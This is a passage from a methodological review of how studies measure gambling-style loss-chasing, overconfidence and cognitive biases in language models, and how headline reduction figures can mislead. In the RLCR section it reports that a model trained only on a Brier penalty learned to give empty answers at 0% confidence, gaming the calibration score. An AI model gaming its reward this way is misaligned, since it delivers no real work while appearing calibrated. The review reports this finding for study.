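The loss-chasing indicator excludes any game in which the model stopped after its first loss, because there is no next bet to measure. Of the 9,600 games in each arm, 6,350 count toward the score under fixed betting and 7,599 under variable betting. So an intervention can change the score by changing which games are included. If it makes the model stop after a loss in the games where it would have bet more cautiously, the average will cover only the games with reckless betting, and loss-chasing may appear to rise even though fewer games continue.

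Researchers must also turn written replies into bets, and the rules for doing so can affect the result. In the slot-machine games, when the program couldn't interpret a reply from GPT-4o-mini, it counted the reply as a decision to stop. Stopping early can only prevent bankruptcies, and the fixed arm had none, so this rule can only have made the difference in bankruptcies between the arms look smaller.

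The rules distorted the results more in a second experiment, where the models chose between leaving with their money and three losing gambles with different levels of risk. Many replies from the two GPT models reached the length limit before they stated a decision, and the program then used whichever option the reply had mentioned last. Asking a model to set its own target raised bankruptcy by 17.0 points (95% interval 15.2 to 18.7). Without that request, GPT-4o-mini seemed to pick the riskiest gamble 44.6% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 35.8%, but the share was about 5.5% among GPT replies that stated a decision. Setting a target raised the share both in the original data and among replies that stated a decision, but a percentage reduction calculated from the original shares would have been meaningless.

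The intervals also need some caution, because games played by one model resemble each other and 1,600 games are therefore not 1,600 independent pieces of evidence about language models. Lee and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with each model treated as a cluster, but only for Gemma and LLaMA, and with two clusters they rely only on the direction of the estimates. Resampling whole games within each model gives narrow intervals, 4.3 to 6.6 points for Gemma and 69.6 to 74.1 for LLaMA. These intervals show how precisely we know the behaviour of these two models in this game. The gap between the two models' estimates, 5 and 72 points, is a better guide to how much a seventh model might differ.

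### A 100% reduction of five points

If a company that let these models bet freely restricted them to $10 a round, Gemma's bankruptcy rate would fall from 5.4% to zero, a reduction of 5.4 points or 100%. Gemini's would fall from 48.1% to 3.1%, a reduction of 44.9 points or 93.5%. Gemma would have the larger percentage reduction, even though the limit would prevent only 87 bankruptcies per 1,600 games for Gemma, compared with 719 for Gemini. Four of the six models show a 100% reduction, from baselines between 5.4% and 21.3%.

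The same thing happens with an intervention that Lee and colleagues did test, telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best decision. With variable bets of up to $70 and 100 games per condition, LLaMA's bankruptcy rate fell from 82% to 47%, Gemini's from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero. LLaMA's drop was the largest in absolute terms, at 35 points, but the smallest in relative terms, at 43%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction, so their relative reduction is undefined. A model that follows the advice never places a first bet, so fewer bankruptcies here need not mean less chasing.

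Across four models with variable bets, prompts that stated both the payout and the win rate had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of additions. Without matching on the number of additions, stating both appears to increase bankruptcy. Claude, for example, went bankrupt in 32.2% of games when the prompt gave both facts and 16.6% when it left out at least one. This happens because prompts with both facts also tended to contain more of the other additions, and bankruptcy rose with the number of additions, from 11.5% with none to 59.0% with all five.

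### Paper and realized losses in language models

A slot machine with a running balance produces only paper losses, so it can't test whether models respond differently to paper and realized losses, as people do. Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested this directly in *Representation Without Control*. They described a past gain or loss to 25 models, as either still open or settled, and asked for two whole numbers: a bet for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a preferred risk level, from 1 to 5. Of the dataset's 54,450 rows, 53,547 contain a usable bet and 49,351 a usable risk level.

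The models' answers clearly depended on the description, but not in the way Imas found in people. Large paper losses raised bets, as paper losses do in people, but small paper losses lowered them. Realized losses also raised bets, whereas people usually bet less after a realized loss.

Walsh and Barkett compared the realized losses with a small realized loss, so their result means that models bet more after a larger realized loss than after a smaller one. They compared the paper outcomes with breaking even on paper. Imas instead compared a paper loss with a realized loss of the same size. Anchoring alone could also explain Walsh and Barkett's result, because a larger loss puts a larger number in the prompt. They mention numerical anchors as a possible influence on the bets.

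They then searched one small model, Gemma 3 4B, for a signal of whether an outcome was settled. They recorded the model's activations for 756 pairs of prompts, each with a settled and an open version, and subtracted the average for the open versions from the average for the settled ones. This difference is a direction, a pattern of numbers that can be added to the model's activations or compared with them. In new pairs, the settled version matched the direction more closely than the open one 91% of the time. The figure was 81% in pairs that asked for a bet or an investment.

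The model's activations therefore contain the information, but adding the direction while the model answered had little effect on its choices. If the signal controlled risk-taking, pushing towards "settled" and pushing towards "open" should have moved bets in opposite directions. Instead, the average bet rose in both cases, by 7 to 15 francs when Walsh and Barkett pushed towards "settled" and by 12 francs when they pushed towards "open". The median change was zero in every case.

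With the push towards "open", 222 of 648 replies also broke the required format of exactly two whole numbers. Replies to prompts written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models broke it about half the time, more than twice as often as replies to prompts written by GPT-5.4. Counting only the correctly formatted replies led to the same conclusion. However, the test covered one layer of one model, and the summaries have no confidence intervals, so a small effect could have been missed.

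Lee and colleagues had more success with a direction built from behaviour. They took a model's activations in rounds where it had bet boldly, given its balance and the stage of the game, and subtracted its activations in rounds where it had bet cautiously. Removing this direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%, relative reductions of 58% and 25%. Adding or removing a different direction, built to predict how aggressively the model would bet, had no clear effect.

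These reductions apply to betting in general, not specifically to betting after losses. In a separate run on Gemma, adding the behaviour-built direction raised bets more after losses than after wins, by 1.2% of the balance for each step in steering strength (95% interval 0.6 to 1.8).

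## How is overconfidence measured, and what makes it fall?

Researchers have to infer loss-chasing from a series of bets. Overconfidence is easier to get at: they can ask a model how sure it is and check how often it is right. The word covers three different errors, though, which the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy separated in 2008:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as expecting eight correct answers out of ten and getting six.
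- Overplacement is ranking yourself too high compared with others.
- Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. If someone gives ranges meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and only 60% of them do, the ranges are too narrow.

A person can be overprecise without overestimating. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe a student who is convinced that she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimated her score and was too sure of her estimate. Most tests of language models ask for the probability that one answer is correct. These tests cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right.

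Overplacement needs an opponent. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate one another and privately state their chances of winning. Two opponents' chances must add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. Before seeing any opposing argument, the models gave themselves 72.9% on average. (Prasad and Nguyen cite a figure of 65% for human college debaters.)

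### Three scores for ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident on five and gets all five right. It is 60% confident on the other five and gets two right.

Mean overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. Here that is 75% − 70%, or 5 percentage points. The model was 10 points underconfident on the first five questions and 20 points overconfident on the others, so the two errors partly cancel in the mean.

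Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, half the answers have a gap of 10 points and half have a gap of 20, so the ECE is 15 points.

The Brier score works on single answers. It is the average of

(c − y)²

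where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer costs 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, and a wrong answer at 60% costs 0.36. The ten answers average 0.145, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honesty pays: if the real chance of being right is 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 90% costs 0.25.

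Researchers use the AUROC to measure whether the model is more confident when it is right, which the earlier scores don't measure directly. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUROC is 0.86.

Two interventions could change the model's stated confidence without teaching it anything. One subtracts 5 points from every stated confidence, and the other replaces them all with 70%, the model's overall accuracy.

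| | Mean overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5 points | 15 points | 0.145 | 0.86 |
| 5 points subtracted from each | 0 | 15 points | 0.143 | 0.86 |
| 70% stated every time | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The subtraction eliminates mean overconfidence and changes almost nothing else. Stating 70% confidence every time also brings the ECE to zero, but a user can no longer tell which answers to double-check. This loss of information makes the Brier score worse. A fall in an overconfidence score alone, such as the one Du reports, therefore can't show whether a model has become better at recognising its mistakes.

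The Brier score also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that guessing randomly on four-option questions, and stating 25% confidence each time, scores 0.1875. This is better than the 0.21 of a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence, because it is slightly easier to predict whether an answer is right when 75% of answers are wrong than when 70% are right.

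### Bins and small samples

Real models state many confidence levels, so researchers sort answers by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. Wide bins hide errors. If a single bin ran from 50% to 100%, all ten answers in the example would fall into it, and the ECE would be 5 points instead of 15. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it, so ECEs from studies with different bins are not directly comparable. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence.

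Small samples inflate the ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated null agent states 70% confidence in every answer, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it answers ten questions, it will often get six or eight right instead of seven. The ECE ignores the direction of these chance errors, so they don't cancel out over repeated tests. The agent's average ECE is about 11 points with ten answers, just under 4 with a hundred and about 1 with a thousand. A researcher who tested it on ten questions before an intervention and a thousand afterward could report a large reduction in ECE even though the agent was perfectly calibrated both times.

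Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. Only one of the 87 valid conjectures fell in the bin for probabilities of 90% or more, and the model failed to resolve it. The gap between the stated probability and the success rate in that bin is therefore 90 points. If the model had succeeded, the gap would have been 10 points, so no result could have made it zero. The bin adds only about one point to the total because its weight is 1 in 87, but it looks as important as any other bin on a calibration chart.

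The overall result doesn't depend on that bin. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. It was overconfident in every bin, so the ECE (51.3 points) is practically the same as the gap between those two percentages. Its Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its probabilities still contained useful information, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

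Some of this gap probably comes from how the list was made. When estimates are noisy, picking the problems with the highest estimates also picks problems whose estimates were too high. A list chosen by somebody else might have shown a smaller gap.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

In the broadest comparison here, Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

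That average hides large differences in both directions. The table shows the eleven models' average on each set, recalculated from the detailed results. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +16.8 |
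| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7.2 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 |

Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives a confidence of about 81% and an accuracy of about 72%. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is again 9 points. Counting each set equally shrinks the gap to about 7 points, which reduces measured overconfidence by more than a fifth even though the models and their answers are the same.

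On HaluEval, unlike the rest, the models rated finished answers instead of writing their own. About half of the answers were deliberately false, and the models stated how likely each was to be correct. HaluEval's 52.1% is the share of true answers in the set, so no model could raise it.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence, producing overconfidence, and as they get easier, accuracy rises above confidence. The limits of the scale also contribute, since a model that answers 96% of questions correctly can be overconfident by at most 4 points but underconfident by much more.

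Some later models tend towards underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released at around the same time, was severely overconfident and scored 0.367. An intervention that only lowered stated confidence would improve Gemini's calibration but worsen Claude's.

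### Predicting when people die

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in subject matter as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This resembles a test of overprecision, since the model must estimate how likely a range is to contain the right answer.

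The US Social Security Administration publishes the probability of death at each age, so the researchers could add up the probabilities inside the range to get the true chance that the guess was right. This avoids much of the sampling noise in an ordinary test, where each answer is either right or wrong.

On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The same models on the same task were 24.6 points overconfident or 11.5 points underconfident, depending only on the margin.

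Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and six were ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed lifespans about equally well, and the best possible guesses would have scored only 56.8%, so nearly all of the difference between the groups is in their confidence. Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rises as questions get harder. This slope would be about 1 for an agent that makes close to the best possible guesses but always states the same confidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely responded to the width of the range.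 DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

The reasoning models may have done better partly because they recalled the mortality tables, which are public. Another model, acting as a judge, found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their answers, and that o3 had done so in half. But the judge found almost no such evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and their ECEs of 4.0 and 6.3 points were lower than that of any chat model (8.5 to 26.7). Recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the reasoning models and the chat models.

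The advantage did not carry over to every task. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 95.7%, but barely half of its answers were correct.

### Changing the questions instead of the model

If overconfidence depends this much on difficulty, a researcher can reduce it by changing the mix of questions. Take LifeEval's hardest questions, with overconfidence of 24.6 points, and suppose for simple arithmetic that it is −10 points on the easy ones:

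- half hard, half easy: 0.5 × 24.6 − 0.5 × 10 = 7.3 points
- 40% hard, 60% easy: 0.4 × 24.6 − 0.6 × 10 = 3.84 points

Overconfidence has fallen by 47%, although the model has not changed. With the measured value of −11.5 points for the easy questions, the reduction would be 55%.

Researchers can unintentionally make a test easier by leaving out refusals, if an intervention makes a model more likely to refuse hard questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided this by counting each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Michael and colleagues instead kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This made the models comparable but cut the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86. When testing an intervention, the safest approach is to score the same questions before and after it, and to report results for hard and easy questions separately.

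### The 90% reduction

The most widely repeated figure for reducing overconfidence is a drop in calibration error of "up to 90 percent". It appears in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, and refers to the training method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary training of this kind gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty:

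reward = y − (c − y)²

This method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10% confidence.

The model has no incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Such answers carry no penalty but score zero, while an honest attempt with a probability p of being right scores p² on average. Even an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average. The researchers also trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, without the reward for being right. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy and ECE were both zero, and the zero ECE would count as a 100% reduction.

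The table gives the ECE in points for three small open models from 2024 and 2025, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning. "Unfamiliar" means an average over five or six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

| Model and training questions | Tested on | Before training | Ordinary training | RLCR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
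| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 53 | 37 | 3 | 92% |
| | Unfamiliar | 40 | 46 | 21 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Maths | 39 | 26 | 10 | 62% |
| | Unfamiliar | 45 | 49 | 25 | 49% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 79 | 38 | 9 | 76% |
| | Unfamiliar | 48 | 48 | 20 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34 | 36 | 23 | 36% |
| | Unfamiliar | 28 | 29 | 17 | 41% |

The 90% figure matches only the first row, where the model answered factual questions similar to those it had trained on. MIT EECS mentions "entirely new" tasks in the same sentence as the 90%, but on those tasks the error fell by 41% to 58%, leaving 17 to 25 points. Damani and colleagues write that the remaining error on unfamiliar tasks is often high in absolute terms.

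The first row also shows calibration error falling only because accuracy rose. Ordinary training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 53 to 37 points, yet the trained model stated close to 100% confidence on nearly everything and had an AUROC of 0.50. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and stating 100% confidence at 63% accuracy gives an error of 37 points.

On HotpotQA, RLCR did more than teach the model to hedge. The AUROC rose to 0.69, so confidence became informative, but the improvement over uniform hedging was modest. The RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time, and stating 62.1% confidence on every question would have given it an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. Its actual Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could have achieved more than four-fifths of that fall. The results on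 unfamiliar questions are more encouraging in this respect, because the AUROC there was almost as high, at 0.68.

RLCR made calibration much worse on CommonsenseQA, an unfamiliar question set. The ECE was 0 points before training, 9 after ordinary training and 30 after RLCR. The RLCR model got 91% of the questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 9 of the 30 points, and the rest must be underconfidence. The model had been trained on questions from which the researchers had often removed the necessary information, and the low confidence it learned there seems to have carried over to easy questions. Damani and colleagues note that ordinary training looked "deceptively" good here, since a model that is always confident will be well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right.

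In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The ECE fell from 34.4 to 14.5 points on maths (a 58% reduction) and from 46.9 to 31.2 on unfamiliar questions (a 34% reduction). They argue that the model's habits before training limit the method. The model gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces.

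Their remedy is to first train the model on examples with a wide spread of confidence levels. When RLCR followed this stage, the ECE fell further, to 8.6 points on maths and 18.2 on unfamiliar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the stage alone cut the ECE, the usual headline measure, by 46%, from 46.9 to 25.5 points. But the AUROC also fell, from 65.7% to 61.2%, which means the model became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

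### How the researchers ask

The wording of a question can change a model's stated confidence as much as training does. When the models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment debated copies of themselves, their average opening confidence was 64.1%. When they were told in the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average fell to 50.0%. Supplying the correct answer removed all of the mean overconfidence at the start, but average confidence still rose to 57.1% by the final round.

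Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared several ways of asking on multiple-choice science questions. For GPT-4o, the average ECE was:

- 29.0 points when they sampled several answers and combined the results
- 23.2 when the model answered and stated its confidence together
- 21.7 when it listed several guesses with probabilities
- 17.9 when it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right
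- 13.2 when it estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them.

These averages are recalculated from the nine subjects in the study. Xu and colleagues report that the last method, which they propose, lowers GPT-4o's error by 58.4% compared with stating the answer and confidence together. That figure is actually Claude 3 Sonnet's, because their table swaps the two models' averages. The correct figure for GPT-4o is 43%.

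The last method also measures something slightly different. Forecasting a score out of ten tests overestimation, while confidence in a single answer also reflects overprecision. The method didn't help everywhere, and on college biology, where Claude was right almost 90% of the time, the error rose from 4.2 to 17.1 points.

The format in which a model states its confidence also matters. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to express confidence in different ways. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was 24.1 points when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high", and 32.8 when it gave a probability. But the three words distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well, with an AUROC of 64.2% against 68.7%. On maths, probabilities had the lower ECE.

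In ordinary conversation, models rarely state their confidence as a number. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) therefore studies phrases such as "I think" and "I am 100% sure". It defines the overconfidence rate as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, this was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The rate doesn't account for how often the model uses strong wording, which was in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Multiplying the two shows that about 5% of all English answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 14% in Mandarin. That is about a threefold difference, while the overconfidence rates differ by less than a factor of two.

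## How are framing, anchoring and similar biases turned into a score?

Researchers need an answer key to score overconfidence, but they usually score anchoring and framing by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. The formula they choose for the comparison can hide a large improvement or show one that didn't happen.

### From two answers to one number

Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases, with gaps for the details of the situation. GPT-4o filled the gaps five times for each management scenario, and a program drew values such as the anchor. The researchers filled any gap the two templates shared with the same text, so the prompts differ only in the part meant to trigger the bias. They checked 300 tests by hand, and three had flaws that could affect the result.

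In the telecommunications scenario, the control version is the budget question alone, and the treatment version adds the anchor of 87%. The score is

k × (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|) / max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|)

where Δ₁ is the control answer minus a reference value, Δ₂ is the treatment answer minus a reference value, and k sets the sign, as in Kraishan's score.

For anchoring, the natural reference value is the anchor, since the bias consists of moving towards it. Suppose the anchor is 87%, and a model chooses 50% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version. Its answers are 37 and 17 points from the anchor, so the score is (37 − 17) / 37, or 0.54. This means the treatment answer is 54% of the way from the control answer to the anchor. If an added instruction brings the treatment answer down to 60%, the shift halves and the score also halves, as it should, to 0.27.

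Most of the tests use a simpler form, in which the reference value is zero:

k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the control answer and a₂ is the treatment answer. In a framing test, the model might rate a supplier on a seven-point scale after reading either that 90% of its deliveries arrive on time or that 10% arrive late. Ratings of 6 and 4 would give a score of (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. For the budget answers of 50% and 70%, the simpler form would give 0.29 instead of 0.54, so scores are comparable only if they use the same reference value.

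Tests for some biases have no neutral version. To test for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, Malberg and colleagues offer two options and label one as the current arrangement, then move the label to the other option in a second version. A model shows the bias if it keeps choosing whichever option has the label.

### When 90 points and 10 points score the same

Dividing by the larger distance keeps every score between −1 and 1, but it causes problems when the control answer is at or near the reference value. In one test, the model is asked how likely it is to go ahead with a risky choice, with and without a new rule that makes the choice safer. The table shows the simpler formula applied to invented answers.

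| Control answer | Treatment answer | Shift | Size of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90 points | 1.0 |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 0.2 |
| 90% | 100% | 10 points | 0.1 |

An intervention that moved the model from the first row to the second would cut the shift by 89% without reducing the score. Moving it from the second row to the third would cut the score by 80%, but the rule would still shift the answer by 10 points. The model would only have become more willing to take risks in general.

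The same thing happens with any other reference value. If the control answer equals it, a treatment error of any size scores 1 or −1. If both answers equal it, the formula divides zero by zero, so the researchers need a separate rule.

Kraishan's score avoids the problem by dividing the shift by the full length of the scale, so shifts of 90 and 10 points on a 100-point scale score 0.9 and 0.1 wherever they occur. Readers of a study that uses the ratio also need the average control and treatment answers, because the score alone doesn't show which one moved.

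### Random variation that looks like bias

Malberg and colleagues compare models by the average size of their scores, ignoring the sign. This stops opposite biases from cancelling, but it also stops random differences from cancelling. For example, a model might answer 40% or 60% by coin flip, whichever version it sees. Half the time its two answers match and the score is zero; otherwise they differ by 20 points and the score is plus or minus 20/60, or 0.33. The signed scores average zero, as they should for a model with no bias, but the absolute scores average 0.17.

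This also explains the study's figure of 0.54 for its random chooser. The simpler formula gives an average size of 65/121, or about 0.54, for two random picks from the eleven budget levels.

Real models also produce some of this variation. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, but a change of wording that shouldn't matter can still change an answer. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, had an average absolute score of 0.32, the same as the far more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Llama's signed averages were only 0.15 for anchoring and 0.10 for framing, compared with 0.41 and 0.38 for Gemini. Llama also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. Much of its 0.32 is probably noise, so more consistent answers would lower the score, as with the coin-flipping gambler.

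The remedy is to average the answers before subtracting, so that random differences tend to cancel. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used the same 30,000 tests but took the difference between a model's average treatment answer and its average control answer.

A lower score doesn't always mean less bias, because a negative score can indicate bias in the opposite direction. Itzhak and colleagues report that further training significantly decreased one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) in OLMo-7B, a small open model. The score fell from 0.04, which is almost no bias, to −0.32, a considerable bias in the opposite direction. They also trained models several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, and the bias scores still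 varied somewhat. A change seen in a single retrained model may therefore be partly due to chance.

### Counting biased answers

Researchers can avoid these formulas by labelling each answer as biased or not and counting the biased ones. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight biases in 45 models. In one example, the model chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%.

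Psychologists helped write the study's 220 scenarios. A program filled in each scenario with 25 sets of specifics and presented it at five levels of detail, giving 27,500 prompts. Some models answered the prompts at several temperatures, bringing the total to almost 2.9 million responses.

The score is easy to interpret, since a fall from 50% to 25% means the model gives half as many biased answers. But without a control version, we can't tell why a model chose the second surgeon. It may have reacted to the word "success", made a mistake in the subtraction or guessed. A model that guessed would count as biased half the time.

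Knipper and colleagues also use a third label, "unrelated", for replies that match neither the biased nor the unbiased answer. These replies stay in the total but don't count as biased. An intervention that made a model ramble instead of giving the biased answer would therefore lower its bias score.

### A rate, a share of cases and a maximum

The abstract of the same paper contains three percentages that look alike but have different meanings.

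Models gave biased answers in "17.8-57.3% of instances", averaged over the eight biases. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest rate, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open model, had the highest. These rates measure how biased the models were, not how much anything reduced the bias.

The second is that larger size "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases". Taken literally, this means that the larger model was less biased in 39.5% of comparisons. The figure doesn't show how large the reductions were or what happened in the other cases. For example, Qwen2.5-72B was less biased than Qwen2.5-32B on four of the eight biases and more biased on the other four. Someone could write that the larger model reduced bias in 50% of cases, although the average rate was 30.6% for both.

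Knipper and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that size reduces bias "by up to 39.5%". That figure seems to be the gap in percentage points between the most and least biased models in the study (57.3 − 17.8 = 39.5), and is probably not a share of cases. These models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters lowered the bias rate by 26.7 points, and going to 72 billion did not lower it further.

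The third is that more detailed prompts reduce most biases "by up to 14.9%". This maximum is in percentage points. The table compares the least detailed prompts with the fourth of the five levels, which adds context, subtasks and a description of a good answer. Its rates are averages over the models, recalculated from the published scores.

| Bias | Least detail | Level 4 | Change in points | Relative change |
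|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (vivid examples seem likely) | 27.8% | 12.9% | −14.9 | −54% |
| Interpretation (reading good or bad into an ambiguous event) | 44.5% | 34.9% | −9.6 | −22% |
| Prospect theory (losses weigh more than gains) | 45.8% | 37.5% | −8.3 | −18% |
| Framing | 52.7% | 46.2% | −6.5 | −12% |
| Representativeness (relying on stereotypes) | 55.8% | 49.3% | −6.5 | −12% |
| Anchoring | 38.9% | 37.9% | −1.0 | −3% |
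| Confirmation (favouring existing beliefs) | 13.0% | 12.1% | −0.9 | −7% |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 33.3% | 45.3% | +12.0 | +36% |
| Average | 39.0% | 34.5% | −4.5 | −11% |

The same data could therefore have been reported as "up to 54%" or "4.5 points on average" instead of "up to 14.9%". Overattribution got worse. Its rate was 14.4 points higher at the third level of detail than with the least detail, which is almost as large as the best improvement, although the abstract gives the harm as "up to 8.8%".

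A maximum also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the largest result is often partly luck. Suppose an intervention does nothing, and chance alone changes each of eight bias scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest apparent reduction will still average about 4 points. Readers can interpret an "up to" figure only if they also see the other results it was chosen from.

### Biased by whose standard?

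To count biased answers, researchers must decide which answers are biased, and this is not always obvious. Another example from Knipper and colleagues offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the sure 100 as biased. But under expected utility theory, the usual economic standard of rational choice, people weigh how much each outcome is worth to them, so a cautious person can rationally prefer the sure 100.

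A more basic problem with the loss aversion test of Malberg and colleagues is that it can count a model as loss-averse for making the better choice. The test offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with even chances of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. They write that the gamble pays more on average, but this is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. With a sure $100 and a prize of $250, the gamble is worth (250 − 100) / 2, or $75, so taking the $100 is better even if only the average payoff matters.

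Bini and colleagues label each answer rational, human-like or other, so two standards for bias can be compared on the same answers. The first counts every answer that isn't rational as biased, while the second counts only answers that repeat the typical human mistake. The table averages their results for six questions about preferences.

| Model | Not rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 47% |
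| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% | 81% |

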